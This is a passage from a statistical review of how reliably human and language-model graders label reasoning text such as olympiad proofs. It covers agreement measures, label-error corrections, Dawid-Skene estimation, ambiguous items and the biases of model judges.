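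The researchers also had pairs of experts mark 50 proofs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted the errors. Exact agreement was lower, at 51%, but every pair of marks was within one point, and weighted kappa was slightly higher, at 0.78. The model wrote this reasoning, but it was deliberately imitating flawed proofs rather than trying to solve the problems.

The gaps between marks give a rough estimate of how often experts would agree on binary labels. Two marks one point apart get different labels at one of the seven thresholds, and two marks three points apart get different labels at three. The average gap therefore equals the sum of the disagreement rates at all seven thresholds. It was 0.62 points for the human-made proofs and 0.49 for the model-written ones, so average agreement across the thresholds was about 91% and 93%. That is similar to the 90.4% in *The Open Proof Corpus*, where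 judges chose between two labels directly. But agreement could be much lower at a particular threshold. If every one-point gap on the model-written proofs had been between a 5 and a 6, experts would have disagreed on 49% of the labels at t = 6.

### All-or-nothing labels from a checklist

The same problem is more severe with a checklist. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scored models' written analyses of business cases against lists of criteria taken from instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria and Gemini 3 Flash Preview met 81.6%. When an answer counted only if it met every criterion, the scores fell to 49.6% and 32.0%, and the gap between the models grew from 6.8 points to 17.6.

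Those scores came from a model judge, so they show how the threshold affects accuracy, not agreement between people. An example illustrates its likely effect on agreement. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria on its list, and two coders each independently overlook any given criterion 2% of the time. They agree on 96% of the individual criteria, but each has an 82% chance of passing the whole answer, so their all-or-nothing labels match 70% of the time.

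To check the automatic scoring, three trained annotators wrote their own criteria for a subset of the questions and graded answers before seeing any automatic criteria or scores. This is a demanding test because annotators can disagree about what a good analysis needs as well as whether an answer provides it. The analyses are reasoning text in a broad sense. Many of the questions have no single right answer, so some of the spread between graders may reflect legitimate differences of opinion.

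### Choosing a scale before coding

Merging marks after coding leaves the original judgments unchanged, but coders given fewer options from the start may judge differently. In that case, even percent agreement can rise or fall.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models judge whether passages were relevant to a search query, once with two labels and once with four grades. Kappa between the models' and humans' judgments ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 with two labels and from 0.09 to 0.24 with four grades. Every model had a lower kappa with four grades on both sets of queries. Yu and colleagues explain that more levels leave more room to disagree. This is true of percent agreement, but Warrens's theorem shows that it needn't be true of kappa.

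A better explanation is that models often graded passages as slightly or moderately relevant when people considered them irrelevant, but seldom gave them the top grade. Ordinary kappa treats these smaller disagreements as complete ones, so weighted kappa would have been a fairer measure for the four grades.

The study also shows that asking for two labels directly and merging four grades afterward can give different results. When the researchers merged the models' grades by the usual rule, which counts only the top two as relevant, the models overrated fewer passages than when they chose between two labels. A model that grades a passage as "related" may well label it relevant if there is no intermediate option. The texts were search passages, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people or models label reasoning.

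In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the average human and model scores using the intraclass correlation, which is closely related to kappa with quadratic weights. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, so fewer levels did not always mean better agreement.

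All three scales allowed fractions, so raters could make equally fine distinctions on each. The result therefore concerns how people and models use a range of numbers more than how many categories they have. The best scale also varied between tasks. These included sentence similarity, toxic language, summaries and moral choices, and most didn't involve reasoning text. The study didn't test a two-label scale, but Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated machine-written language more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones.

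## From agreement to label errors and corrected accuracy

Agreement figures describe how often two coders' labels match, but people who use the labels want to know how many are wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* estimates this from its double grading, in which two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both labelled. If each judge mislabels a share p of the proofs, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

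0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

The solution is p = 0.05, an error rate of about 5% per judge, which the researchers consider low for a dataset this complex.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.95, because two judges who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. That is implausible for former olympiad contestants, but agreement alone can't rule it out. The agreement figure also has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the first solution could be anywhere between 3.6% and 6.5%.

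The assumptions matter more than the margin of error. The equation requires that the judges err independently and at the same rate, and that every proof has a true label.

### What agreement can and cannot bound

With two labels, a disagreement means that exactly one coder is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree. Let D be the share of texts on which the coders disagree and S the share on which both are wrong. Their two error rates add up to D + 2S, so the average error rate is

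D/2 + S.

In the corpus, D is 9.6%, so the average error rate is at least 4.8%. The assumption of equal error rates hardly affects this average. If one judge were perfect and the other made all the errors, their error rates would be 0% and 9.6%, which also average 4.8%.

For a given agreement rate, the average error rate depends on S, the share of proofs that both judges mislabel. If their errors are independent, S is p², or about 0.26%, which is roughly one of the 500 or so proofs that two judges graded. If both judges instead missed the same flaw in 5% of proofs, the average error rate would be 9.8%, and they would still agree 90.4% of the time.

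Two judges can make the same mistake without influencing each other, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 19.2% of proofs contain a subtle flaw that each judge has a 50% chance of missing, and the judges make no other errors. They then disagree on 9.6% of all proofs and both miss the flaw in another 4.8%, so their average error rate is 9.6%, almost twice the corpus's estimate. If the chance of missing each subtle flaw is m and disagreement stays at 9.6%, the average error rate is 4.8%/(1 − m), which is 6% when m is 20% and 16% when m is 70%.

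The corpus's judges probably made some errors of this kind. Most of their disagreements came from flaws that one judge had overlooked, and a flaw that one careful reader misses is more likely than most to be missed by another. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* hints at the same problem. It compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions and suggests that the grader might catch nuances the experts overlooked, although it sometimes missed high-level logical errors.

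Adjudicators don't read the texts the coders agree on, so estimating S requires someone to carefully reread a random sample of them. For example, if both coders pass 40% of the texts and a careful reader finds flaws in 10 of 100 of those, about 4% of all texts have a shared wrong label. With the corpus's level of disagreement, that would raise the average error rate from 4.8% to at least 8.8%. The rereading would add 100 readings to a project that collected 5,000 labels, which is a small increase.

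### How errors bias a reported accuracy

Labelling errors in opposite directions cancel, so wrong labels don't always distort the reported accuracy. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model that judged whether recommended items were in a catalogue made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but these changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

Every overlooked flaw raises the measured accuracy, because the judges label an incorrect proof "correct". In the corpus, 43% of the proofs are labelled correct. If the judges' error rate was 5% and every error was an overlooked flaw, only 38% of the proofs were truly correct. The judges would then have passed 5 of every 62 flawed proofs, or about 8%.

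It therefore helps to describe a coder by two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct texts that the coder labels correct, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect texts that the coder labels incorrect. The texts labelled correct consist of the correct texts that the coder recognised and the incorrect ones that got through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

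Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the corpus's judges had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected accuracy would be

(0.43 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.33/0.88 = 37.5%.

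As a check, the judges would pass 98% of the correct proofs (36.75% of all proofs) and 10% of the incorrect ones (6.25% of all proofs), which adds up to the observed 43%.

The direction of the bias depends on how good the model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the reported figure is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity)

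and too low when it is above. For the judges in this example the dividing line is 0.10/0.12, or 83%. They would flatter most models but slightly underrate a very good one, since a model that makes few mistakes gives them few flaws to overlook. Errors also shrink the gaps between models. If the judges have the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the observed gap is 0.88 times the true one, so a real lead of 20 points looks like 17.6.

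### Finding the two inputs

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, researchers need some texts whose true labels they know. Lee and colleagues want to correct a model's judgments, so they treat human labels as the truth. Researchers who want to correct human labels need more accurate labels, such as those from a panel of experts who spend much more time on each text.

They can also create texts with known flaws. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* drew a target grade at random for each human-made proof and chose errors that would bring the proof down to that grade under the marking scheme. If a coder passes such a proof, the mistake can be detected without a second coder.

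Another possible source is *LeanPRM* (2026), a collection of 10,634 prose proofs whose labels come from the proof checker Lean instead of human readers. In a blind audit of 100 proofs from the unfiltered pool, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 labelled correct.

Artificial flaws may be easier or harder to notice than those models make when trying to solve a problem. *LeanPRM* had to remove incorrect proofs in which the faulty step included a statement of the error. Coders would have caught these very easily, and their measured specificity would have been too high.

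The sample of reference texts also adds uncertainty. Let r be the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If the study has n labelled texts, and the reference set has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect texts, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The table applies this to the example, with 5,000 labelled proofs.

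| Reference texts | Corrected accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 37.5% | 36% to 39% |
| 200 correct and 200 incorrect | 37.5% | 34% to 41% |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 37.5% | 31% to 44% |

Without the correction, the interval would be 42% to 44%, which is narrow but excludes the true value. With 50 reference texts of each kind, the corrected interval is so wide that it includes the uncorrected 43%.

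Almost 90% of the variance in the last row comes from uncertainty about specificity, so incorrect reference texts are more useful here than correct ones. A rule derived by Lee and colleagues gives a best split of about three incorrect texts for each correct one. With 100 reference texts, this split reduces the margin of error from 6.3 points to 5.6.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the results of a classifier with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and a new sample of the papers under review. They resampled whole papers because results from the same paper are not independent. Proofs of the same problem are not independent either, so whole problems should be resampled.

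The formula understates uncertainty when a coder makes no mistakes on a small reference set. For example, a coder who passes all 50 correct texts has an estimated sensitivity of 1, which the formula treats as certain. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each count before calculating the interval.

### When the correction makes matters worse

If the observed rate is lower than 1 − specificity, the corrected accuracy is negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where the specificity for one catalogue depended on three labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result, which seems right.

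The correction is also unstable when coders are poor, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures.

Correcting for label errors can widen a false gap between two models if coders judge one model's texts more accurately than the other's and the correction ignores this. For example, suppose models A and B both have a true accuracy of 37.5%. The coders have a sensitivity of 0.98 for both models, but their specificity is 0.90 on A's proofs and only 0.80 on B's, because B writes more persuasively. They would report an accuracy of 43% for A and about 49% for B. If the researchers measured specificity only on A's proofs and used it for both models, the corrected figures would be 37.5% and 44.6%. The correction would widen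 the false gap from 6.3 to 7.1 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case with real data. Model judges labelled the answers of two small, older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. Human coders could also be misled more easily by one model's style than by another's.

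Separate corrections need more reference texts and can leave a comparison undecided. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately and carried over all the uncertainty. The interval for the difference included zero, so the paper concluded the corrected result couldn't support a headline claim.

### Combining two labels

When two coders have labelled every text, researchers can count a text as correct only if both coders passed it, count it as correct if at least one did, or send disagreements to adjudication. Each rule has its own sensitivity and specificity. The table assumes that 43% of the texts are truly correct and that each coder independently mislabels 5% of the correct texts and 5% of the incorrect ones.

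| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported accuracy | Texts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coder only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 5.0% |
| Both must say "correct" | 90.3% | 99.8% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| Either may say "correct" | 99.8% | 90.3% | 48.5% | 5.7% |
| A third, equally good coder settles disputes | 99.3% | 99.3% | 43.1% | 0.7% |

The first two-coder rule is conservative and the second is lenient. The conservative rule mislabels slightly fewer texts than a single coder does, and the lenient rule mislabels slightly more. The figures they produce are almost ten points apart. Adjudication gives a figure between the two that is very close to the true one, and it is worth the effort because only 9.5% of the texts need a third reading.

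The conservative rule does much better if the coders err mainly by overlooking flaws. With a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.90 and a true accuracy of 37.5%, one coder alone would report 43% and mislabel 7% of the texts. Requiring both coders to say "correct" would give 36.6% and mislabel about 2%, because a flawed text would be scored as correct only if both missed the flaw. Accepting either coder's "correct" would give 49.4%, which is far too high.

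These figures also assume that the coders' errors are independent. If both coders miss the same flaw in 5% of the texts, every rule in the table, including adjudication, counts those texts as correct.

### Estimating errors without reference labels

Researchers with several coders can estimate error rates without reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where the recorded answers could be wrong and the true ones were unavailable. Their model gives each coder a separate sensitivity and specificity.

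The calculation, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's choice for each text. It treats these labels as true and estimates each coder's error rates and the share of correct texts. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each text is correct, giving more weight to the better coders. These probabilities replace the provisional labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

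This weighting can overrule a majority. Suppose 37.5% of texts are correct and two lenient coders, each with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80, pass a proof. A third coder with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 rejects it. The two possibilities have these relative weights:

correct: 0.375 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018

incorrect: 0.625 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.025.

The probability that the proof is correct is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.025), or 42%, so the model sides with the careful coder.

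Two coders are too few for this method. Their labels produce four counts, only three of which can vary freely once the total is fixed. The model has five unknowns: the share of correct texts and each coder's sensitivity and specificity. Three coders produce eight label patterns, so seven counts can vary freely, and the model then has seven unknowns.

Two coders' labels leave a lot undetermined. In the imaginary study of Anna's keys, the four counts (118, 17, 7 and 58) fit both of these accounts exactly.

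| | True accuracy | Coder 1's errors | Coder 2's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coder ever passes an incorrect answer | 71.5% | Rejects 5.6% of correct answers | Rejects 12.6% of correct answers |
| Neither coder ever rejects a correct answer | 58.0% | Passes 22.7% of incorrect answers | Passes 10.8% of incorrect answers |

More answers of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. The researchers would need a third coder, some reference labels or a further assumption. The corpus's estimate of 5% depends on the assumption that both judges have a single error rate for correct and incorrect proofs alike.

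*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, explains that three coders are enough under mild conditions if they label enough of the same texts. It also describes results that need only pairs of coders, provided many coders overlap in different pairs. The corpus had 13 judges, and so 78 possible pairs, but only about 500 shared proofs, or six or seven per pair.

Adding more coders doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) states that the model's key assumption is that coders' labels are independent once the true label is fixed. If three coders all overlook a reversed inequality, the model therefore treats their agreement as strong evidence that the proof is correct.

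*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence for model judges, because they often share training data, and concludes that researchers can then calculate only bounds. Researchers can calculate such bounds for human coders too. If they are confident that sensitivity is between 0.95 and 1 and specificity between 0.85 and 0.95, an observed accuracy of 43% implies a true accuracy between 33% and 42%. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that 43% is too high.

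### Texts with no single true label

All of these methods assume that each text is either correct or incorrect. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), which describes software for Dawid and Skene's model, aims to estimate an item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". A proof with a reversed inequality clearly has a well-defined true class, because a judge who missed the error would change the label after seeing it. The true class may be less well defined for the answer about Anna's keys, because the two coders might discuss the sentence about Ben at length and both keep their labels.

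If both labels are defensible, neither coder has made an error, and the lower bound of D/2 no longer holds. If a third of the corpus's disagreements were of this kind, the bound on the error rate would fall from 4.8% to 3.2%. The share is probably smaller than a third for proofs, since most disagreements about them came from overlooked errors, but it could easily be larger for explanations.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset that helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Four annotators judged whether one statement followed from another in 500 items and explained each label in writing. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Annotators who rejected their earlier label had evidently made a mistake, while those who still accepted it had a stable interpretation.

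The two definitions of error gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on these items when an error meant departing from the consensus, though this difference may be exaggerated because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' own labels. When an error meant rejecting one's own label, the odds were about a third lower. Annotators therefore stood by many of the labels that differed from the consensus.

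Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth. A mixture of the two seems a fairer description, because whether a reviewer accepted a label depended almost as much on the item as on the reviewer. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators who consistently agree may share a bad habit rather than a valid interpretation.

Researchers who code model reasoning could use the same test. After a few weeks, they could return disputed texts to both coders with both written justifications, without names, and ask which labels are acceptable. This would require only the short justifications that projects such as the corpus already collect.

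Coders can also mark such texts when they first code them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares asking raters for one label with asking for every label they consider reasonable. Two coders might agree that 50% of texts are clearly correct, 30% are clearly incorrect and 20% could be either. If they must choose one label, and one coder labels the doubtful texts "correct" while the other labels them "incorrect", they report accuracies of 70% and 50%. Their labels match on only 80% of the texts, although they have the same opinion of every text.

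Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models acting as judges. Judges selected by their match with single forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings. The study was about choosing a model judge, and its tasks were not specifically about reasoning, but forced labels hide the same information when people code explanations. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggests adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The paper proves that without such an option, one can't tell from the forced labels which texts raters considered open to either answer, even if the raters never make mistakes.

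Leaving out disputed texts can make a model look better than it is. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on social media posts and found that larger models tended to do best where human annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models' labels match a person's much less often on texts that other people label differently. Both studies concern classification rather than written reasoning. In studies of reasoning, the disputed texts are likely to include many of the half-right explanations that researchers most want to understand.

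Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure when some disputes have no right answer. Suppose that in 15 of the 24 disputes about Anna's keys, one coder admits an oversight, which leaves 7 of those answers correct and 8 incorrect. In the other 9, both coders stand by their labels. The model's accuracy is then 125 out of 200 (62.5%) if these 9 answers all count as incorrect, and 134 out of 200 (67%) if they all count as correct. The adjudicated figure of 64% is within this range, but reporting it alone would hide that 4.5 percentage points depend on how one reads the codebook.

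## Using a language model as a coder

Double coding, adjudication and reference sets all need people who can follow a proof, and their time is expensive. Language models are much cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, a study from August 2026, the open model GPT-OSS-120B marked 200 olympiad proofs for 32 cents. The meaning of an agreement figure depends on whether the model replaces both human coders, serves as the second coder beside a person, or only flags possible errors for a person who chooses the label.

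### Three roles for a model

When a model replaces both coders, it labels every text and people label only a sample. Agreement between the model and people on that sample measures how well the model reproduces human labels. Agreement between two runs of the model, or between two models, can't replace this check because it measures only how consistent the model-generated labels are.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the second coder is a model, because low agreement could mean that the codebook is vague or that the model is bad at checking proofs. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders and GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, labeled proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory. When the models that wrote the proofs had received only the question, kappa averaged 0.68 between two people and 0.50 between a person and GPT-4o. If the only coders had been one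 person and GPT-4o, the researchers would have seen just the 0.50 and might have blamed the codebook.

A model that only flags possible errors assigns no label, so its agreement with human coders can't be calculated. The useful figures are the share of real errors that it flags and the share of its flags that are real errors. Agreement between the human coders can be misleading if they read the same flags, as some judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* did.

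Disagreements between a model and a human coder can also show which responses to recheck. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) compared a model judge with a human annotator on 100 responses and found five disagreements. Rereading those five showed that the human had made the mistake in three of them, but it could not reveal errors that the human and the model had both made.

### Strictness in a panel of judges

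The August 2026 study used IMO-GradingBench, the 1,000 human-marked solutions from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. A proof passed if its human mark was at least 6 out of 7. The model judges received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, and could give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points.

On a sample of 200 proofs, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the human labels 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.72 in the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model that cost about 100 times as much, agreed 85.5% of the time in its only run. A sample of 200 is too small to rank judges this close together.

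Three cheap models then judged all 1,000 proofs. In the table, precision is the share of the proofs a judge passed that people also passed. Recall is the share of the proofs people passed that the judge also passed, which is the judge's sensitivity if the human labels are correct.

| Who must pass the proof | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.855 | 0.777 | 87.9% | 31.0% |
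| At least two models | 0.744 | 0.912 | 86.3% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 0.815 | 0.812 | 87.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 0.640 | 0.953 | 80.1% | 50.8% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. People passed 341 proofs, so a recall of 0.777 means that the three models together passed 265 of those. These 265 are 85.5% of all the proofs the models passed, so the models passed 310 proofs, or 31.0%.

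Requiring all three models to pass a proof is stricter than taking a majority vote. The two rules agree with people about equally often, but their reported accuracies differ by almost 11 points. The majority vote suits someone who doesn't want to miss a correct proof, while the strict rule suits someone collecting correct proofs as training data, who would want high precision. Even so, people had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the strict rule passed.

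DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes closest to the human pass rate of 34.1%. It disagreed with people on 127 proofs, but it passed 63 that they had failed and failed 64 that they had passed, so the differences nearly cancel. This balance did not hold when the study repeated the test on ProofBench, where people had passed 22% of the proofs and the published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek passed only 17%. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.61 while Gemma's rose from 0.60 to 0.73, which moved Gemma from the worst single judge to the best. The strict rule again had higher precision and lower recall than the majority vote.

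Some disagreements came from the model judges' scale. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges passed but human graders failed, 32 had human marks of 4 or 5. The judges couldn't give those marks, so a judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1, which fails, and 6, which passes.

The wording of the prompt also affects how strictly a model grades. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, gave one small model several prompts for judging the same 204 proofs. With a general prompt, the model passed nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With a prompt written for olympiad proofs, 58% of the proofs it passed were correct, but it passed 87% of the correct proofs. The prompt serves as the model's codebook, so a study should publish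 it for the same reason it would publish a codebook for human coders.

### GPT-5 against the corpus's human labels

*The Open Proof Corpus* tested model judges on 292 of its proofs. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, matched the human labels 89.3% of the time in a single pass and 90.8% of the time by majority vote over five verdicts. Two human judges agreed 90.4% of the time, so the researchers describe the best models as human-level judges.

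The human figure comes from all the proofs in the corpus that two people graded, not from these 292. The 90.8% also has a margin of error of about 3 points at this sample size, so the 0.4-point lead is too small to be meaningful. The comparison does show that GPT-5 matched a human label about as often as a second person would.

Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so failing every proof would match 64% of the labels. GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, matched 61%. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that labels a proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule matched 65% of the labels, and a small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts matched 75%. Both relied on patterns in the corpus rather than on checking any steps. Models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which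 wrote more correct proofs than others, separated sections with hyphens.

### From agreement with labels to accuracy

GPT-5's 90.8% is not its accuracy, because some of the human labels are wrong. If 95% of them are right, as the corpus's researchers estimate, and GPT-5's errors are independent of the human ones, its accuracy r satisfies

0.908 = 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r).

The solution is r = 0.858/0.90, or about 95%. Even a perfect judge would match only about 95% of these labels, because the rest are wrong.

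The result changes if GPT-5 and the human judges tend to miss the same flaws. Let S again be the share of proofs that both mislabel. People mislabel 5% of the proofs, and GPT-5 and the human labels disagree on 9.2%, so GPT-5's error rate is

9.2% − 5% + 2S = 4.2% + 2S.

| Wrong human labels that GPT-5 repeats | S | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.8% |
| About one in 20, as with independent errors | 0.2% | 95.3% |
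| Half | 2.5% | 90.8% |
| All | 5% | 85.8% |

All four rows give 90.8% agreement, so the agreement figure can't show whether GPT-5 is slightly more accurate than the human judges or makes almost three times as many errors. GPT-5 and the human judges probably share some errors, as people do with each other, in which case the 5% estimate of the human error rate is also too low.

Wrong human labels become a bigger problem as judges improve. When a model correctly flags an error that the human missed, it is marked wrong, so a better judge may not score higher. Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B matched 87.7% of the labels, and concluded that the test set was unsuitable for evaluating strong judges.

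### Errors that models share with each other

Researchers who replace human coders with several models may hope that the models' errors will cancel out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models had to choose the better of two responses, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and by a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth

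n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three models, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine older models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. Dawid and Skene's method for weighting coders hardly helped, as one would expect, because it assumes independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that automatic judges agreed with each other more than with human labels.

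None of these three studies used proofs, so the effect may be larger or smaller for proofs. They are still a good reason not to treat a high kappa between two models as evidence that their labels are correct.

Shared errors can also distort comparisons between the models being scored. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge that would have answered a question wrongly itself passes the same wrong answer from another model and rejects the right one.

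### Incomplete proofs and a model's own proofs

Some model judges give too much credit to unfinished work. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark competition proofs from 0 to 7 without a reference solution. It tended to give too many points to proofs that people had marked from 0 to 4, often crediting an incomplete outline. On one set, its marks differed from the human marks by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the mean human mark would have reduced that average error to about 1.9 points.

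Even so, Gemini separated good proofs from bad ones well at a threshold of 5 points. Giving a proof 3 points instead of 1 is a large error, but it doesn't change the proof's label at that threshold. At a threshold of 3, the same error would have inflated the reported accuracy. The model's marks came closer to the human ones when the researchers gave it reference solutions and had it write a marking scheme first.

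Some language models mark too leniently and others too harshly. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. All three had a reference solution and a marking scheme. No model in the study's main comparison reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the human marks, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest kappa was 0.53.

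Models also have trouble judging their own proofs. In the corpus, o3 matched 76.9% of the human labels on its own proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4% and o4-mini 81.3%. Each did better on proofs by the other three models in the comparison, but the fourth model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were too generous to their own proofs.

The August 2026 study has weak evidence that a language model scores proofs from related models more leniently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked fewer proofs correct than the experts did for every model it judged. The shortfall was 6.9 points for o3 but only 2.8 for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model from the same company. The sample is too small to establish a real difference, but a bias of that size would unfairly raise DeepSeek-R1's score by about four points relative to o3's.

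*GTBench* shows how much a judge's errors can vary between the models it scores.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by people, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked to reason step by step | 0% | 18% |

Each percentage covers only 11 proofs, so one proof changes GPT-4o's figure by 9 points, but the errors still go in opposite directions. Nader and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's verdicts on Gemini to the length of Gemini's step-by-step answers, which averaged more than 7,600 words. The human graders also had trouble finding the argument in them. GPT-4o would have looked almost perfect if the researchers had checked it only on GPT-5's proofs.

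### Easier judgments

Models are more reliable when they only have to compare a final answer with a reference. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to label solutions to three sets of mathematics problems. Its labels matched human labels for 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of the test solutions by Llama-3.1-8B in the three sets. Each set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so chance agreement was 50% and the kappas were about 0.82, 0.90 and 0.87. These are higher than most kappas for proofs, but the labels concerned the answers and not the reasoning.

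GPT-4o mini also labelled all the solutions that a second model, Mistral-7B, produced, but nobody checked those labels by hand. The 91% to 95% range therefore applies only to Llama's solutions, and Afzal and colleagues advise caution about the Mistral results.

Newer judges are almost always right on this task. By October 2026, *MathArena* was using a model to compare final answers on research-level questions. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested the model on all earlier editions of the benchmark, it agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses.

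They also found a way to judge longer responses without checking a proof. For their BrokenArXiv benchmark, they ask models to prove statements known to be false, so any claimed proof must be wrong. The judge only has to decide whether the response claims a proof, silently changes the statement, admits failure or says the statement is false. This is the judge that agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses. For complete proofs, they use Lean instead, because model judges may be biased and human grading is slow and expensive.

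### How to validate a model coder

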